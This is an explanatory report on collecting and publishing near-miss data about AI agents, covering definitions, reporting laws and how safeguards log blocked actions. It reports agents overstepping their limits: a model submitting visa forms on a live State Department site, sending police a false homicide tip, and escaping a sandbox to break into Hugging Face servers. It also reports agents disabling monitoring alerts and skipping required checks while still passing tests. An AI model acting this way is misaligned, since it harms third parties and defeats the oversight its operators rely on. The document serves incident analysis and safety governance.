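# Near-miss data from AI agents: collecting and sharing records of blocked, reverted and undone actions

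## What counts as a near miss when an AI agent acts

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have long collected reports of near misses and studied them alongside accidents. Companies and governments are now starting to do the same for AI agents, which are software built on language models that carries out tasks by operating other software. An agent can edit code, send email, fill in web forms and change database records, and it can get any of these wrong. For an agent, a near miss is an action that would probably have caused harm if nothing had stopped it, reversed it in time or made it harmless by chance.

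Agents act through tool calls, each of which is a single request to do something through software, such as running a command or sending a message. The language model writes the request, the code around the model passes it to the tool, and the model receives the result and uses it to write the next request. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. If a chatbot had written the same commands, they would have had no effect until someone ran them.

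Several safeguards can prevent a tool call from taking effect. A permission prompt pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or refuse a particular call, which helps only if the user reads the prompt. A classifier is a separate model that examines the proposed call, often with some of the surrounding conversation, and stops calls that look dangerous without anyone having to watch. A sandbox confines the agent to a closed environment, such as a copy of one folder with no network connection, and any call that tries to access something outside it fails. A block occurs when a safeguard or a person stops a call before it runs. A checkpoint is a saved state of files, a database or a conversation that a user can restore if they dislike what the agent has done. Reversals include restoring a checkpoint, reverting a code change and cancelling a queued email.

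Safety-critical industries are interested in near misses partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. These ratios come from medicine, and Wei and Heim apply them to AI only conditionally. But even a much lower ratio would give investigators far more to study than accidents alone.

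Near-miss records can also show a cause before anyone has lost data. A misread instruction that leads to a blocked deletion today can lead to a completed one tomorrow in a product that lacks the block. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Wei and Heim also cite research from 1999 for the claim that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. That can only hold where the two share causes, and where the number of near misses falls because fewer occur rather than because people have stopped reporting them.

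### Four questions for a reviewer

A log entry that reads "blocked" or "restored" is not enough to show whether a near miss took place. A reviewer who can also see the surrounding conversation can decide by asking four questions.

To decide whether an action was a near miss, the reviewer works out what it would have done, using the exact arguments of the tool call and the state of the system at that moment. A command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder is empty but serious if it holds the only copy of a year's accounts. Agents often work behind more than one safeguard, so if the classifier had let the deletion through, the server might still have refused it. A reviewer who assumed that every remaining safeguard would work would find almost no near misses in well-protected systems, which may well be the systems with the best records. It works better to imagine that there were no safeguards,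 ask what the action would then probably have done (meaning more likely than not), and note the remaining safeguards separately. If harm would have required several unlikely events, the action does not count as a near miss.

*Was it outside what the user authorized?* Authorization depends on the instruction itself, any limits the user stated, the standing rules of the deployer (the organization that runs the agent in its own systems), and what any reasonable person would take the instruction to exclude. If a user asks an agent to wipe a test machine, the data loss is not a mishap, because the user wanted the data gone. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the model treats it as an instruction. Following that text is outside the user's authorization, however faithfully the agent does it. A refused request for malware belongs in records of misuse, because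 the user wanted the harm.

An agent's action may be stopped or undone by a fixed rule, a sandbox, a classifier, the user at a permission prompt, a restore, a stranger at the receiving end, or luck. If nothing stops or undoes it and harm follows, the event is an accident. Identifying what intervened also helps an investigator find evidence, since each safeguard logs only its own interventions.

A near-miss record should state how severe the likely harm was and how reversible it was. An overwritten draft and a wiped payroll database can both qualify as near misses, and a dataset without a severity grade would count them equally. The grade should describe the likely harm rather than the worst imaginable one. Reversibility depends on who could have undone the action and how soon. A deleted file may survive in last night's backup, but nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read.

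The same task can produce a near miss or any of the events people confuse with one. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from its database.

| Type of event | What happens | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The agent issues a command that would delete every customer in one region. A permission prompt appears and the user refuses. | The action was unauthorized and probably harmful, and a person stopped it. |
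| Accident | The same command runs, and staff cannot serve those customers until the evening. | Harm occurred, even if a backup later restores every record. |
| Hazard | The agent's account has the power to delete the whole database, but the agent never issues such a command. | A dangerous condition exists without any action. |
| False block | A classifier stops the deletion of records that really are duplicates. | The action would have done no unwanted harm. |
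| Change of mind | The agent removes the right records, and the user restores them because she would now rather archive them. | A reversal took place, but the agent did what the user had asked. |

In a raw log, a near miss and a false block both appear as a deletion and a refusal to run it. Only the contents of the records distinguish them. A blocked agent may also retry several times with different commands. All the blocks, retries and reversals that belong to one attempted action form a single episode, which counts once.

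### How existing definitions treat events without harm

There is no agreed name for an event in which an AI system goes wrong without causing harm. Under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues quote, an AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Anything that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" is an AI hazard. Hazards therefore include both blocked deletions and excessive permissions that no agent has ever used. This broad category may suit a regulator looking for sources of danger, but it suits a dataset badly because a count of hazards would combine actions with standing conditions, which have no common unit.

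Wei and Heim define a hazard as a condition of the system. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment. A situation can lead to an incident, which is either a near miss or a harm event. The blocked deletion is therefore an incident, while the unused permission remains a hazard. Wei and Heim offer this as a working definition and do not claim that it can be applied as it stands. For example, it does not specify how likely harm must have been for an event to count as a near miss.

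In slides from May 2026, NIST, the US federal standards body, proposed two categories of AI incident. One covered attacks on AI systems. The other covered trouble caused by the AI itself and required harm "resulting from AI use or failure", which excluded harmless events. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued voluntary guidance for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents. This guidance replaced harm with loss of control as the criterion. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term) occurs when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" undermine the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or secure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become such an incident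 but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

For the agencies, a near miss is a near breach of control, even if it did not come close to causing damage. If an agent escapes its sandbox but affects nothing outside it, and the action was significant, that is a full control incident. Under a harm-based definition, the same escape is at most a near miss, and perhaps only a hazard.

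The word "uninstructed" also affects how the agencies classify actions that result from prompt injection. They treat these actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them, and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer defends the distinction by arguing that an outsider making a system misbehave is very different from a system crossing a boundary unprompted, even if the two produce similar headlines. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, considers the exclusion a blind spot for the affected organizations. An engineer who wants to know why a model departed from its task needs to exclude the injected cases, but the owner of a deleted file has lost it in either case. A near-miss dataset can serve both by keeping the injected actions and recording, for each event,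 whether an attacker supplied the instruction.

### Five hard cases

A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, and remote branches are the copies on a server that colleagues share. The agent issues a command to delete several remote branches, and a classifier blocks it. Whether this is a near miss depends on facts that the record of the block does not contain. If the branches held colleagues' unfinished work, it is a near miss, because few people would read "clean up" as permission to delete that work. The near miss is more severe if the work existed nowhere else, and less severe if a colleague could have restored it from a copy on her own machine. If every branch had already been merged into the main code and the user meant to include remote branches, the classifier produced a false block. What the user does next is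 often the best evidence. For example, approving the same deletion a minute later suggests that the block was false. If neither the repository nor the conversation settles the question, "undetermined" is a more accurate label than a guess, and the classifier's own verdict should not be used to decide.

When a user restores a checkpoint only because the agent's code was ugly, the event is not a near miss, since the user had asked for code and the code would have done no harm. But a restore after an agent has deleted the user's tests can leave the same trace. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to compare the state before the restore with the checkpoint and see what the agent had changed. The user's stated reason helps but doesn't settle the question, because someone may discard ugly code without noticing that the agent also overwrote a configuration file.

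If an agent deletes a company's production database and engineers recover all of it after several hours of downtime, the event is an accident. A reversal makes a near miss only if it comes before the action harms anyone, and here customers had already lost the use of the service for an afternoon. The recovery did prevent a much greater harm, the permanent loss of the data, but a dataset that records the event only as "outage, several hours" omits this. It makes sense to record one episode labeled "accident", with separate fields for the harm that happened and the harm that the backup prevented. If nobody had been using the database that night and the engineers had restored it before morning, the same command would have been a near miss.

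The fourth case is real, and the definitions classify it differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model may sometimes have closed the practice copy by accident. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications and processed none. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one of them to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025.

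The submissions were plainly outside what the testers had authorized. It is less clear whether they would probably have caused harm. Without the department's own screening, consular staff would have spent time on applications that nobody meant to make, and false entries would have sat in a government system. That is enough for a near miss of low severity. Under the OECD definitions, the event is at most a hazard, because no harm was done. Hoefer finds that it looks a lot like a control incident in the federal sense, and a complete one, since the model did cross from a practice environment into a live government process. The public statements differ in the same way, with Anthropic assessing the damage and the White House the breach. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic on "minimal real-world impact" and the White House on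 "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. The number of events also depends on the unit counted. Twenty forms make at least two episodes, and more if the 19 came from separate test runs.

Anthropic did not block or reverse the submissions. They went through as successful tool calls, and the applications came to nothing because they were incomplete and the department did not act on them. In a statement quoted by PJ Media, Anthropic says it found most of the cases it disclosed in October by reviewing past transcripts. It began that review in July with its cybersecurity tests and later widened it to less serious events.

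In another case from the same disclosure, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on July 18 when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal reports that the model had instructions not to log in or share personal information, but none about submitting forms. That omission hardly affects whether the tip was authorized, since a request for example tasks is not a request to invent testimony. The police department's spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it.

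Suppose an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for evaluating advanced models, submits malicious code to an open-source project, and the project's maintainer reads the code and rejects it. If the project is real and the testers never told the agent to attack it, this is a near miss, potentially a grave one, since everyone who installed the next version would have received the code. If the project and its maintainer are simulated, nobody was in danger, so the result is evidence of a hazard and belongs with evaluation data. In the real case, the agent's log shows a contribution submitted without error. The only sign that someone averted a harm is the rejection in the project's review history, and the maintainer may not know that an AI agent wrote the code.

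Cases like these limit any dataset that a company builds only from its own safeguards. TechRadar recommends that organizations treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and rely instead on the logs of the system that received them, because the agent does not write those logs. The article's author works for a security company and has an interest in the advice, but the Philadelphia case supports it. The article reports that between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions during training or evaluation, and about half of these reached an outside party. The author has counted over 80 such actions.

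### Lucky successes

An agent can also take the right action by luck, without checking whether it is right. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a "latent failure" or "near miss". In their main example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer writes that she booked that morning, and the airline's AI customer-service agent cancels the reservation without looking up the booking date. If she told the truth, the database ends up as it should, and the agent passes a test that examines only the final state.

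To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM Research examine the whole trajectory, the sequence of messages and tool calls in one run. They start from ToolGuard, an earlier framework that uses language models to turn a written policy into short programs called guards. Each guard checks the policy's conditions for using a tool that changes the state of the system, such as the tool for cancelling a reservation. After a run, the method replays the guard for each state-changing call with the same arguments. Whenever the guard looks something up, such as the booking date, the method searches the earlier part of the trajectory for that lookup or another that would have returned the same information. The customer's word does not count as a lookup. If the method finds no such lookup, the agent acted without the knowledge the policy required, and the call counts as a latent failure.

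They ran six models on the airline portion of τ²-verified, a corrected version of a standard benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Each model attempted 50 tasks four times, for 200 runs per model. Depending on the model, between 85 and 144 of those runs contained a state-changing call. In 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs with such a call, or 4% to 8.5% of all runs, the agent reached the correct final state without making the checks. The most commonly skipped check was confirming that a new flight was available before changing a customer's flights. Agents also charged or refunded the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

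These percentages rest on few events, from 8 runs for GPT-oss-120b, which had the lowest share of all runs, to 17 for GPT-5-chat, which had the highest. Ranking models by them would be unreliable. The rate also depends heavily on the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found latent failures in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly, while search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20% of the same runs because it often missed lookups that the agents had made. The perfect match covers only about 28 positive cases from one benchmark, labelled by one person.

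Whether lucky successes, or latent failures, belong in the same dataset as blocked deletions and stray visa forms depends on whether one is judging the agent's way of working or a particular action. Rabinovich and colleagues judge the way of working. An agent that cancels on the customer's word would do the same for a liar, and they warn that such habits become dangerous once people set out to exploit them. The four questions apply to particular actions, and most latent failures do not meet them. The customer and the airline's policy both allowed the cancellation, and nothing had to stop it. It came close to harm only if the customer might well have been lying, and a benchmark with simulated customers cannot show how often real customers lie. The unchecked flights are a closer call, because a flight can become unavailable without anyone lying, and the agent was truly lucky if flights on that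 route were usually full.

It makes sense to record latent failures as a separate type and leave them out of the near-miss count. They are found by replaying a written policy, so they turn up only where one exists, and a company that began to look for them would see its total jump although its agents had not changed. They are worth keeping because no safeguard fires and no user complains, so nothing else records them. A company also can't infer their frequency from visible failures, since Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a model broke the policy outright and how often it skipped a check without consequence. A latent failure becomes a near miss in the full sense when the skipped check would have failed and something else prevented the harm, as when the customer did book last week and a clerk notices before the refund goes out.

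## Who holds the records and why few are published

To decide whether an event was a near miss, a reviewer needs to know the user's instruction, the tool call, the state of the system at that moment and what happened next. This information is usually split among the model vendor, the vendor of the agent product, the deployer, the user and the operator of the service the agent acted on.

Suppose a wholesaler gives its sales staff an agent that works in their mailboxes. An employee asks it to send one customer the new price list. The agent addresses the message to a mailing list of 300 customers and attaches a file that shows every customer's private discount. The mail service holds outgoing messages for one minute, and the employee cancels this one with 20 seconds left.

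The model vendor receives the conversation and returns a tool call that sends the message. It then receives the tool's result, "queued". The employee cancels the message in her mailbox, so the model vendor receives nothing further, and the event looks like a success on its servers. The product vendor sees more, because its software displays the conversation, shows any permission prompt and passes the call to the mail service. But it learns of the cancellation only if the mail service reports back.

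The mail service has a record of the cancellation and the exact times, but not the instruction. If the agent works through the employee's own account, the log looks as if she wrote the message herself and then cancelled it. The wholesaler can look up who is on the mailing list and which discounts are confidential, and nobody can grade the harm without that information. Only the employee knows why she cancelled. She may have noticed the 300 recipients or spotted a typing error in the first line.

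TechRadar describes a similar split for agents in general. A vendor that hosts an agent has the agent's trajectory, while the company that uses it has the audit logs of its own cloud services, code repositories and login system. To link the two sets of records, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both, such as a message number that both the agent product and the mail service store. Without one, she has to match entries by account and time, which fails when a person and several agents act through the same account. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarizes an article in which an expert at BeyondTrust urges organizations to check how quickly they can distinguish a user's actions from those an agent took in the user's name. BeyondTrust sells identity security and paid for the article, but the email case shows that the difficulty is real.

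If the wholesaler runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own computers, the model's developer sees nothing. Matias and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting has to cover the whole supply chain of a deployed agent. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems and know which vendor is responsible for what, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that the workshop found a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. Unless a contract requires it, the mail service has little reason to tell the model vendor that an employee cancelled one of its agent's messages.

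### Deleted logs and unlinked requests

A party may also no longer have its part of the record when someone asks for it. Companies' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Vendors commonly delete these requests and the model's replies after a fixed period, and some business customers sign contracts under which the vendor keeps neither. The vendor may still be able to count blocks for such a customer, but its staff can't reread the conversations to tell near misses from false blocks, so the count mixes the two.

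Short log retention is a problem because these events can take months to surface. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. TechRadar cites 84 days between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice to that country, and roughly four months before Google confirmed a breach by its Gemini model. Logs that expired after 30 days would have been gone in all three cases. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for the logs because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov notes in its account of the workshop.

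The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on October 16 recommends keeping records of rejected actions and tool calls to the extent an investigation needs them. That conflicts with the usual privacy advice to store as little as possible. National Law Review suggests that companies reconcile the two with their retention schedules and any duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit before an incident occurs.

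Even complete logs can be hard to assemble into events. An agent product sends the model vendor a new request at nearly every step, and the vendor often has no identifier that ties together the requests of one task. The steps of many tasks reach the vendor interleaved, under the same customer's API key. Lebanon24 reports that in BeyondTrust's research, coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt.

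Each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so the vendor can try to match requests by their shared text. This fails when the product shortens the history to save space or hands part of the task to a second agent. The vendor may then count a blocked deletion and two blocked retries as three events instead of one episode. It also cannot calculate the share of sessions that contained a block, because it does not know where each session begins and ends.

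### Why companies keep their records private

Organizations that have usable records rarely publish them. One reason is the work involved, since someone has to read each blocked action in context before a count means much. The other reasons are legal exposure, reputation, confidentiality, competition and security, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Legal exposure is the best-documented reason few records are published. A company is in a worse position in court if it knew of a danger before an accident, and near-miss records can show that it knew. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into the platform's servers. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent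 hack* that Bonta calls this "entirely foreseeable". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. A near-miss dataset would contain events such as an earlier escape that did no damage.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also speaks of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* traces that figure to OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from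 each defendant for every violation it proves, so a longer list of events could mean a larger penalty. No court has ruled on these claims.

The case shows that a plaintiff will use such records. One can reasonably infer that companies hold records back for this reason. Hoefer argues that a candid report is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it sets out what failed and what the company knew at the time. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can claim legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court.

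Not publishing also carries a legal risk. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California contrasts the 27 loss-of-control incidents OpenAI had published with the more than 80 it had reported to investigators. Bonta alleges a lack of transparency as well as unsafe testing, and says the company failed to give detailed information on dozens of incidents. This risk is a persuasive reason to publish events that an outsider or an investigator is likely to discover. It is a weak reason to publish a record of the wholesaler's email, because nobody outside would otherwise hear of it and the record could turn up in a later lawsuit.

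The evidence on reputation is anecdotal. A company that publishes first can attract headlines that rivals with the same problem avoid. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. When Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip, the Philadelphia police criticized the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it, according to Hoefer.

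In theory, investors add to the pressure. A company that offers shares to the public has to describe the risks that matter to buyers, and those buyers could later use a published near-miss rate against it. Hiding a known pattern is also risky, because shareholders can sue over what a company left out. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa applications and the police tip. The planned listing evidently did not prevent that disclosure, although it may have affected how much the company said.

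Companies also cannot count on keeping an event secret, and a company that reports its own failure can at least explain it first. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced its part in it on July 21. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI companies themselves.

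Organizations may also earn some credit for candor. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* praises the UK AI Security Institute for disclosing the choices in its own test design that had left room for agents to misbehave. But this is one commentator's view, and the institute is a government body with no customers to lose.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason not to publish. Agent logs contain other people's private information, and in the email case the tool call alone contains 300 addresses and the attached discounts. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident data omits an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and its browser history, which could help investigators but may be sensitive. A vendor under a confidentiality agreement cannot publish such material without the customer's consent. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding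 counts of near misses by type and severity, if each group is large enough that no customer can be identified.

The argument that competition discourages publication rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. A near-miss count published with its denominator shows rivals how heavily customers use a product. Publication also puts diligent vendors at a disadvantage, because a vendor with a careful detector will report more near misses than one that barely checks. The California Legislature responded to the general worry by requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing incident reports to other agencies.

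Yet competitors do share safety information when they control who receives it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it would rarely cover an agent that deletes the wrong customer records. The institute found the details of how companies use it unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that it wants timely information to reach "the right sets of actors", which it could achieve while telling the public very little.

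Block logs could also help attackers. If a log shows that a classifier stopped one wording of a dangerous command and let another through, anyone who reads the log learns a wording that works. Eurasia Review raises this danger as a precaution and cites no attack that began with a published report. It recommends giving the technical details to regulators and affected operators in confidence and publishing a summary.

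Another answer is to delay publication. Hugging Face described the two flaws in its dataset software that the agents had exploited. One exposed stored credentials, and the other let outsiders run code on its servers. Such a description is much less useful to attackers once the flaws are repaired everywhere. Weaknesses in a classifier are harder to fix permanently, because a new wording may succeed after the old one fails. A vendor may therefore have reason to withhold individual classifier records for longer, but this doesn't justify withholding annual totals.

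### What companies publish anyway

Vendors do release some figures, typically when they launch a product or after an incident. A vendor that wants customers to accept fewer permission prompts from an agent has to persuade them that an automatic safeguard is good enough, and an error rate is the obvious evidence. But the vendor chooses the test and the date, and has no similar reason to publish an update if the rate gets worse.

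After an incident, the pressure to publish comes from outside the company. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breach on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. Anthropic began searching its old test transcripts in July. The table lists the main counts published since then. A dash marks a count reported without a denominator.

| Publisher | What it counted | Denominator | Withheld or unknown | Reported by |
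|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from July 2026 | About 17,600 agent actions in one intrusion | – | Behavior in other runs of the test | IBTimes UK |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs | 122 runs | Rate with all safeguards on | Eurasia Review |
| OpenAI, to November 2026 | 27 losses of control, by California's count | – | More than 50 others, reported to investigators | IBTimes UK |
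| Anthropic, October 2026 | 20 visa applications, a false police tip and other actions | – | Events in customers' use | Hoefer |
| Unnamed AI laboratory | 6 incidents | 141,006 evaluations | Type and severity | Lebanon24 |
| Four AI companies, July to October 2026 | Roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions | – | Names of several victims | TechRadar |

The rates in the two rows with denominators cannot be compared. The British institute found unauthorized activity in 8.2% of its runs, roughly 1,900 times the unnamed laboratory's rate of about 0.004% of evaluations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the vendors' safeguards to see what the agents could do at their most capable. Eurasia Review therefore warns against treating the institute's result as a failure rate for commercial products. The laboratory's figure comes from a summary of a sponsored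 article, which does not explain what counted as an incident.

All the counts come from training, testing or evaluation. A company that tests its own model is the vendor, deployer and user at once, so it holds most of the record and needs no customer's permission to publish it. The counts also lean toward failures that got past a safeguard, since about half of the 30 or so accounts in TechRadar's tally involve an outside party who could have noticed. Blocks that worked and emails an employee cancelled in time are largely missing.

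### What reporting rules require

Mandatory reporting could override these incentives, but the rules in place in late 2026 cover few near misses. The Hugging Face breach was a completed intrusion, in which the agents found credentials, ran code on the company's servers and opened five datasets over about two and a half days. A rule that does not cover that breach will not cover a blocked attempt at the same thing.

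California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds listed in the statute require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which can occur without harm, is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires developers to report only a narrow range of near misses.

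Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). This is unsurprising given the definition, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents but nobody had died or been injured. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

The public will see little even of the incidents that do qualify. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that developers have 15 days to report an incident and that public-records laws do not apply to the reports. The office publishes an anonymized summary once a year, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law delays and aggregates what is released, it meets several of the companies'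 objections to publication, but it covers only a very small class of events.

Falling below the reporting threshold did not protect OpenAI from being sued. Bonta relies on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on the definition in SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses. But in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor and does not say that developers should report every such event.

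New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Matias and Zhang describe it as a law on critical harms from frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power spent on training. A near miss by an ordinary office agent would therefore fall outside its main focus, whatever the agent had been about to do. Matias and Zhang also argue that the act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. One likely reason is that the agency it creates both monitors incidents and enforces the law, so a company that files a report may be giving the agency evidence to use against it.

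Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An action that a safeguard stops in time therefore does not have to be reported under Article 73. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which probably delays the practical effect of Article 73.

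Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, also criticize the draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident in one occurrence. This leaves out harm that builds up through many small steps or through several agents reacting to one another. The guidelines also provide no structured channel for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers. In the email example, the only person who knows why the message never went out would have no such channel for reporting it.

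Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the act, which a voluntary code of practice spells out. The code sets its own deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which may be why OpenAI notified EU authorities of an event that fell below California's threshold. GovAI still considers the EU system incomplete because it requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Its brief recommends that the EU and US states extend mandatory reporting to near misses.

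The US federal government has made a broader but less detailed demand. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI developers "immediately disclose" any incident their models are involved in and promptly repair the damage. No process for doing so existed yet. Hoefer reports that a few days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design one. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means right after the incident or right after the developer detects it. In the Philadelphia case, the police heard of the false tip in early October, soon after Anthropic found it but more than two months after the model sent it. A deadline that runs from detection would have allowed most of that delay.

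Of these texts, only the voluntary practices of October 16 explicitly address near misses. They recommend that organizations first make any report the law requires, then share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The Hugging Face breach looks like a control incident under the agencies' definition. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want details made public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

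The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies list unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, so the wholesaler could try to report its cancelled email as a near miss. It would have to argue that an office mail agent is capable enough to count and that one misaddressed message is significant, and it is not required to report the email at all.

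## Collecting and labelling blocked and refused actions

A company that wants near-miss data for its own use can start with the actions its agents attempted but never completed. Fixed rules, sandboxes, classifiers and users all stop tool calls, and each leaves a different kind of record. Someone has to read the logs afterwards to find the near misses that nothing stopped in advance.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good main example because Anthropic has published the design of its safeguards and the format of its logs. The agent works in a programmer's terminal or code editor, where it reads and edits files and runs commands.

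### Fixed rules and sandboxes

A fixed rule blocks every tool call that matches a pattern, whatever the user asked for. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. The ban stops an agent from wiping a shared drive, but also from clearing out a temporary folder it created a minute earlier, so many of the blocks under such a rule may be false positives. If a dangerous command is worded in a way the pattern doesn't cover, the log contains no block.

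Claude Code can send an event to a company's own monitoring system whenever the software or the user accepts or rejects a tool call. According to Anthropic, the event includes the time, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision and its source. It leaves out the command unless an administrator has switched on detailed logging. Without that setting, a reviewer can see when Claude Code rejected a shell command, but not whether the command would have deleted a database or listed the files in a folder.

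The source of the decision is also vague. Its value is "config" whenever the software decided without asking the user, and the event does not show whether company policy, personal rules or the session's permission mode applied. Claude Code even uses "config" when a permission prompt fails for technical reasons.

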